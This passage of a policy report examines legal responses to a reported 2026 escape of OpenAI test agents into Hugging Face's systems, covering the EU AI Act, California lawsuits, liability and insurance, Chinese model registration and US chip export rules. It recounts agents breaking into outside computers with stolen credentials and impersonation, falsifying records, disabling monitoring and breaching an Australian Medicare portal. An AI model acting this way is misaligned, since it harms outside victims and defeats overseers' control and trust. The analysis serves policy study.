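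A formal request is harder to evade than a meeting, because the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers even if it finds no other violation, as a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web. California's Office of Emergency Services has no equivalent power under SB 53.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI could dispute whether the Act's safety duties applied to the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers who favor a broad reading of this exemption say it covers OpenAI's tests. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype for a small number of employees, and OpenAI never planned to sell it.

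Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and an unplanned escape is hard to describe as a trial. One could still argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents entered Hugging Face's computers, because outsiders then faced the danger that the exception exists to control.

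Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI could answer that the article covers only the development of models that eventually reach the market, which would exclude a prototype that never will.

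The Commission may not need to settle this question, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made a Hugging Face machine execute their code and copied private data to a public page. If OpenAI's June preview put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release would no longer cover it. OpenAI might argue that the test version, which had fewer safeguards, was a different model from the one it sold, but the underlying model was the same. A case limited to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks considerably stronger than one based on the prototype.

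Such a case would not close the larger gap in the Act. If the lawyers are right about Article 2(8), a developer could test its most capable model for a year with safeguards off, and the Act's safety duties would begin only when it released a version to customers. Lawmakers and legal experts have begun to ask whether the EU should amend the Act to cover the testing period.

### Australia's Medicare portal

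In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning stricter rules for AI.

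Australia could not have relied on California for an earlier warning. The breach would have counted as a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it injured someone or demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk. Even when an incident qualifies, the law names only California's own authorities and the US federal government as possible recipients of the report. A government that wants to know when a foreign developer's agents enter its systems needs its own reporting duty or an agreement with the developer's home country.

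### Who revealed what

Little of what the public knows about these incidents came from mandatory reporting:

| What became known | Who made it public | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | July 16 |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI | July 21 |
| Anthropic's models had entered three outside organizations | Anthropic | July 31 |
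| OpenAI had missed warnings since May | OpenAI | August |
| The agents' motives and their falsified records | METR and Redwood Research, with OpenAI's permission | August 26 |
| OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website | Reuters | Early September |

The report on the German wiki is the only entry where a company is known to have used a legal reporting channel, and the law may not have required the company to do so. The subpoena and the EU's requests can compel OpenAI to provide more information, but officials may keep the answers confidential.

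The investigation by METR and Redwood Research was unusually open, and Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand complete records. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous volume of records, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

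Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the public still does not know what OpenAI knew and when. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how strongly OpenAI encouraged the agents to succeed at any cost.

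Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily are also penalized for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced investigations and hostile headlines over incidents they helped reveal, while a competitor that kept a similar escape secret would have avoided both. When KQED published its article in July, no other frontier developer had disclosed a containment failure. The others may have had better security, failed to detect incidents, or kept them secret. Meta has since reported incidents.

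### What one break-in says about catastrophic risk

An AI system has now escaped into another company's computers, a risk that a skeptic could reasonably have called hypothetical before July. The developer did not notice for a week. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no need of a hostile goal, and many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake. If the information they wanted had been on a hospital's network, they might have disrupted patient care just to pass the test.

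The incident is much weaker evidence about how often such escapes will happen or how bad they could become. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its public products have, and it let some agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers. The company says its usual protections would have detected the attack. The agents wanted information and had no reason to destroy anything, so their success does not show that they could have caused mass casualties. The incident also provides no evidence about whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

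*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Agents that are better at falsifying records could leave investigators with much less to find. The evidence from July cannot confirm this forecast, but waiting for confirmation would mean waiting for an attack that nobody detects in time.

To estimate how often an escape leads to catastrophe, officials would need many cases, including those in which nobody was hurt. They would need about 300 comparable escapes without a catastrophe to rule out a risk above about 1% per escape, because at a 1% risk there is still roughly a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 300 escapes. SB 53's requirement of death or injury keeps most of these cases out of the state's records. Even a complete count would partly describe older models, so officials would learn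 more from studying how the agents got out in each case, how long they went unnoticed and what stopped them.

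## Lawsuits and insurance after harm occurs

As Pho reported, SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but California has older laws that apply to every business. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two of them in San Francisco Superior Court. Neither law mentions AI or requires a death. Liability can therefore cover conduct that legislators did not foresee, although courts usually act only after something has gone wrong.

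### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models could act deceptively and destructively to finish a task, but still removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment they could break out of, and missed or ignored weeks of signs that they had escaped. He also writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, while the company says it traced the attack after an internal alert.

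OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

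The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarizes how Bonta uses each of them. Bonta calls it unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. The alleged fraud includes OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation, so Bonta treats deception by the agents as deception by the company. The alleged unlawful practice is creating a public nuisance.

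A public nuisance is something that damages health or obstructs the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as smoke from a factory. Bonta argues that the testing itself is the nuisance, because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. If the claim rested only on the break-ins, OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into the computers of a few organizations, which are not a community.

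Ten California cities and counties previously sued former makers of lead paint under nuisance law, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million toward removing the danger from homes. But a state judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021. Unlike the lead already on walls, the danger from OpenAI's next test depends on how well the company has repaired its controls. OpenAI says it has isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring, which could help it argue that the nuisance is over.

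OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its new system for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but it is a weak legal defense because a company cannot excuse an unsafe practice by showing that its competitors share it.

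The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and Vinyas's list of the claims also omits SB 53. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. If those policies are part of the framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish, the same facts might also support a claim under that law.

### Small penalties and a potentially large order

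The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The two named defendants are OpenAI's for-profit company and the foundation connected to it. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The claim about misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more, because a court can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each. An incorrect sentence about safety testing on a website with millions of visitors could lead to a similar dispute over how many violations occurred.

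Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and stop the practices that created the nuisance. The profits may be hard to calculate because the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. A court order would matter more for catastrophic risk than any of these payments. It could require stronger isolation of test environments, continuous monitoring or inspections by an outside expert. If OpenAI disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court.

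However, the request is vague about what OpenAI should do. Vinyas notes that other states' suits make more specific demands, from disclosing incidents to stopping work on new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. A judge would have to decide what "adequate" containment requires engineers to do, perhaps years after the tests in question. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts that the case will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

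### Private suits over runaway agents

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI before the state did. Its September 29 suit accuses the company of violating California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone's computers without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

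LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 1, 2026, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without it, OpenAI could have argued that the agents, not the company, chose to attack Hugging Face. But the law does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The alerts in May and June support part of this argument, but knowing that agents had reached the internet is different from knowing that they were breaking into another company.

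LASST must also explain why it is entitled to sue. The ban on the autonomy defense refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the victim was Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law also requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property.

In November, four other nonprofits brought a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that developers were investigating thousands of unauthorized attacks and similar losses of control. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Much of their evidence of future danger comes from warnings by the companies' own leaders, which make it harder for the companies to call a disaster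 unforeseeable. However, a judge may think legislators should decide whether an entire industry can continue.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should set safety rules in advance. He identified four conditions that determine the answer:

1. If companies understand their risks better than officials do, liability has an advantage because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
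2. If the harm could exceed a company's assets, liability gives the company too little reason to prevent it, so rules are better.
3. If victims might never sue, because the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace, rules are also better.
4. If harm is rare, liability costs less to administer, because courts work only when there is a case while regulators have to supervise everyone.

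Developers know far more than officials about frontier models, and mass-casualty events are rare, so Shavell's points about knowledge and administrative cost favor liability even for catastrophic risk. His other two conditions, whether the developer could pay for the harm and whether it would be sued, strongly favor rules. If an attacker downloaded a model and used it to make a virus, there might be no record of the conversation, and the victims' families might never learn whose model the attacker had used.

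Everyday harms can also escape lawsuits. New York applicants who never learn that software rejected them are unlikely to complain or sue, so audits are useful even though employers can easily pay damages. Shavell concluded that the best policy usually combines liability with regulation, because each can partly correct the other's weaknesses.

### Chatbots and their users

The suits against Character.AI, whose service lets people talk to invented characters, come closest to the situation in which Shavell favors liability. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Unlike the victims of an epidemic, she knew which company to sue and had records of the conversations. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those that the app was a defective product.

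That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The suits were probably one reason Character.AI restricted minors' use, but legislators and regulators were also pressing the company to protect children.

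Kentucky sued Character.AI over similar harms. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state cited the suicides of two children, aged 13 and 14, and alleged that minors could easily bypass the service's age limits and content filters. The state also accused the company of telling parents that the service was safe. It asked for a permanent injunction, which could protect children whose parents would not have sued.

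OpenAI faces many cases of this kind. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for negligence, deceptive practices and other alleged wrongs, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, including through dangerous medical advice, as Boone reports. British Columbia has sued the company over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that it failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

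### The EU's product liability rules

American courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product. The EU's revised law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Defects and causation are difficult to prove with a complex AI system, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If proof remains excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court can presume it. The damage can include death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and loss of property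 or private data.

A family in Garcia's position could therefore have an easier case in Europe. The directive would do little for a rejected job applicant, because it does not cover discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, including some about discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025 after legislators failed to agree.

The directive also has gaps that matter for frontier models. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face could not have done so. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, so the directive would probably not cover a research model that escaped from a test. Most member states let a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could raise this defense after a catastrophe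 caused by an ability that nobody had found in testing.

### When a company cannot pay

Even a strong claim is worth little if the company has no money. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Character.AI said a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

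People with unsettled claims must share what is left with the company's other creditors. If all the claims totaled $320 million and the whole $32 million were available to pay them, each creditor would get ten cents on the dollar. The service will continue under its new owner, and buyers in this kind of sale can usually take over a business free of most old claims.

A company that knows it cannot pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. But if the company is worth only $50 billion, the most it can pay, its own expected cost is at most $50 million a year. The company would therefore expect to lose money on a safeguard that removed the danger for $200 million a year, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected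 harm.

The problem disappears when the same company causes many small harms. If 10,000 customers each have a valid claim for $10,000, the company owes $100 million, which it can pay. Spending $60 million to prevent those claims would save it $40 million. Liability therefore gives a rich company a good reason to fix a chatbot that often gives harmful advice, but a much weaker reason to guard against a single event that would bankrupt it.

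Frontier developers are now worth far more than $50 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On paper, it could pay for $1 trillion in damage, but most of its value depends on investors' hopes for future profits and would shrink quickly if one of its models had just caused a catastrophe. If the shares lost 90% of their value, the company would be worth $175 billion, and its expected cost in the example would be $175 million a year instead of $1 billion.

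Some harms would cost more than any company is worth. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it judges safety measures. By that measure, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion. Shareholders would not have to cover the damages the company couldn't pay, because they can lose only what they invested.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases if the same conduct could have led to a disaster too large to compensate. Companies would then pay for such risks while they are still solvent. For example, if each escape by an agent had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, a court could add $100 million to the damages for an escape that did little harm. After 80 such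 escapes, the developer would have paid $8 billion in extra damages.

The proposal would address the limited-assets problem by making near misses expensive. Its weakness is that too few escapes have occurred for anyone to estimate the 1-in-10,000 figure well. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, OpenAI would probably owe less than $20 million in punitive damages, however serious the danger had been.

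### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. Developers would then pay for the risk every year through their premiums, before any disaster happened. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $1 trillion would need to charge at least $1 billion a year to pay the expected claims. If a $200 million safeguard cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the premium could fall to $200 million, saving the developer $800 million a year.

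Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge more for bad practices, make the developer pay part of any loss, or refuse coverage. It may also fund safety research. These measures work only if the insurer understands the technology and has enough at stake to pay for the inspections.

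Competition can weaken these efforts. To win customers, an insurer may charge too little or accept a checklist in place of a real inspection, and some have encouraged customers to hide information. Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to buy ordinary liability insurance. He prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophic losses, ideally through a single specialized insurer that the major developers own together. Because each member would share the cost of the others' accidents, each would want the others to be careful. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear its own risk.

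Trout expects insurers to do the most good where a disaster would hurt people who are not an AI company's customers. Customers can abandon a dangerous product, but the victims of an epidemic or an escaped agent may have had no dealings with the developer. He also finds that overconfident founders and a race for market share make AI companies likely to neglect rare disasters. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

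US law requires each nuclear power site to carry $500 million of private insurance. After a larger accident, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. The system guarantees victims some money quickly, and the insurers inspect the plants. The insurers can also draw on decades of operating records, which do not exist for frontier AI models.

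The available insurance may be much too small to cover harm from AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. quote a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers provided $50 billion of cover for the $50 billion company in the example, victims could recover at most $100 billion of the $1 trillion in damage. Insurers would still have a reason to inspect the company, but the premium would reflect only the part of the loss they had agreed to pay. Governments would still need to set a legal minimum for safety to address the other $900 billion.

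### Expert doubts and the cost of disclosure

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 US specialists to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for preventing AI catastrophes over three rounds. The specialists doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they became more skeptical about feasibility as the study went on. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI lowest.

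The experts made these judgments in January and February 2025, before SB 53 became law and well before OpenAI's agents escaped. Illinois has since passed a law requiring annual audits, so at least one measure whose political feasibility they doubted has proved possible. They also thought Congress was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and so far it has not.

Lawsuits can discourage the disclosure that those experts favored, by adding to the disadvantages companies already face for being open. Bonta used OpenAI's published research against it, including its report that internal agents had disabled monitoring. But a court may also treat silence as deception, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is now part of the case against OpenAI.

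Romanosky and colleagues recommend well-designed disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws. Legislators could also protect companies that promptly report near misses by barring plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. Companies would remain liable for any harm they caused, and investigators could still prove that harm from other records.

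## Licensing in force: China's model registration and US chip export controls

Licensing can prevent harms that lawsuits could only compensate for afterward. Two large licensing systems for AI are already in force. China requires companies to register certain generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The United States requires exporters to get permission before sending advanced AI chips to China and some other countries.

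### Who must file in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company can therefore train a model, test it and let its staff use it without filing anything.

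The duty to file covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, a description broad enough to include almost any popular chatbot. A company assesses its service's safety and sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national office must complete the filing before the service starts. The company must file the algorithm separately, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can register the app with the local office instead.

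Filing works as a license because a service has to pass the assessment before release. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 local registrations at the end of 2025, so the number of filed services grew by two-thirds in ten months. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, which lets users check that the model is on the register. The regulator's announcement doesn't include the number of rejected applications, so outsiders cannot tell how often the review stops a service.

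### What the Chinese tests measure

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Companies have to check samples from every source of training data and reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also inspect the model for backdoors, hidden triggers that make it misbehave. At least 90% of a sample of the model's unfiltered answers must be free of 31 types of risk.

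According to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, testers ask the model 1,000 questions to check its content and, in a separate test, 300 questions that it should refuse. A model can pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers. In the second, it must refuse at least 95% of the questions, so it can pass with 15 missed refusals.

The 31 types of risk fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of types | Examples |
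|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harm to privacy, reputation, or physical and mental health |
| Unreliability in specialized services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers |

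All five groups concern the content of answers, and most of them correspond to deployment harms or political censorship. None of the types in these groups is a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a virus, attacking computer networks or evading the developer's control. CSET, which translated the standard, wrote that the State Administration for Market Regulation's draft focused mainly on preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the final version while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

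The tests would still catch some dangerous answers. A direct request for instructions to make a biological weapon would probably count as terrorism or a danger to health, and the standard requires models to refuse "obviously extreme" questions. But it also requires them to answer all others, so a novice who asked about one laboratory technique at a time, without mentioning a weapon, might get the help they needed from a service that fully complied with it.

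The 90% pass rate is also an average. If testers spread the 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 types, each type would get about 32. A model could fail every question about three types, about 97 in all, and still pass the content test. That may be tolerable for copyright infringement, but not for instructions to make the virus.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, agree that the current rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems. But they consider the system a useful foundation because the government already requires an assessment before release and has shown that it will set numerical pass marks. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 sets any. Chinese regulators could extend the existing standard to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, although setting a pass mark for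 this would be much harder than setting one for pornography.

### Loss of control in newer Chinese texts

Chinese officials have begun to treat AI as a possible cause of disasters. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control as risks, and makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Separate emergency guidelines from the same month define four severity levels for incidents and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

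The framework and the emergency guidelines are not binding. The 2025 standard is also officially a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because regulators use it to assess filings. The Interim Measures bind companies but do not require tests for loss of control.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is also binding. Its new article on AI gives the state tasks such as supporting research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security oversight. It doesn't mention loss of control or require developers to test for it, though officials could cite the article to justify more detailed rules.

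Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, voluntarily agreed in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before making them public. But a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, found that only three of 13 developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

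The government can also act quickly without a law on loss of control. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work continuously and use other software. China's computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited but real example of an AI system departing from its user's intentions. The restriction came after the agent was already in wide use, which would be too late for a model that can help start an epidemic.

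### How a US export license works

The US system controls the chips that developers need to train and run large models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license to export a product or to move it from one foreign country to another. The exporter describes the product, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other departments. For the most sensitive exports, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", so it normally refuses the license. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without that presumption.

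The main measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Since late 2023, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a license for export to China. Some slower chips also need one if they have high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them to match a faster chip.

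The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave its aim as limiting China's ability to modernize its military. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks, disrupt them or spread disinformation. The stated aims therefore include some catastrophic risks, but only as threats from foreign governments and companies, which excludes an accident in a US laboratory.

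### The rule that covered model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the destination. It would also have required a license to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The compute threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in California's SB 53.

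The control on weights covered the transfer of trained models, which chip controls cannot prevent. Training the virus model might take thousands of chips for several months, but a copy of its weights could fit on a portable hard drive, and the recipient would need far fewer chips to run it. A developer would have needed permission to send those weights to many foreign data centers, and BIS could have made security measures a condition of approval. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

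The rule would not have restricted what a company did with a model inside the United States or whether it published the weights, and it would not have applied to weights that anyone could download. It would also have done little to deter theft directly, because thieves would not have applied for a license.

Chipmakers and allied governments objected to the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 19, 2026, through its rule on remote access, which also deleted the control on weights. Until then, companies could not be sure which of the older requirements still applied.

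### The chip rules in late 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now qualify for case-by-case review. These limits include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

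Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay orders from US customers. For each chip model, they may ship to China at most half as many chips as they have shipped to customers in the United States. A US laboratory independent of the exporter must test samples to confirm the chips' performance. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Iran, North Korea and Russia. None of the conditions requires the buyer to test the AI models it trains or to prevent them from escaping.

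A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a data center anywhere to get a license if it uses US chips to supply more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already supplying more than that have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The limit does not apply to systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops.

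Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H200 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take more than five years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so nobody could train one of the largest models at a single site below the limit. The same chips could complete the final training of a smaller but still influential model, DeepSeek's V3, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this training took about 2.8 million hours of chip time in 2024 on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H200. The limit applies to each data center or linked group of data centers, so a company could also rent from several unconnected ones.

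| Transaction | US licensing policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to a user in China | Case-by-case review, with the conditions above |
| More powerful chips to China | Presumption of denial |
| Controlled chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Case-by-case review |
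| Controlled chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | License required, except for US companies that meet reporting rules |
| Weights of advanced closed models | Specific control withdrawn |
| Chips for a US developer's use in the United States | No export license needed |

The new limit on rented chips is far below what the government may allow through direct sales. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could apply to sell up to 500,000 to China, about 660 times the rental limit for one site. BIS could refuse the applications, but sales on that scale would make the rental limit nearly irrelevant.

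### Smuggling and rented chips

Chip smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave no records. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures are very uncertain, but 140,000 chips would be enough for several very large training runs.

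Prosecutions account for a small part of that. On the day President Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

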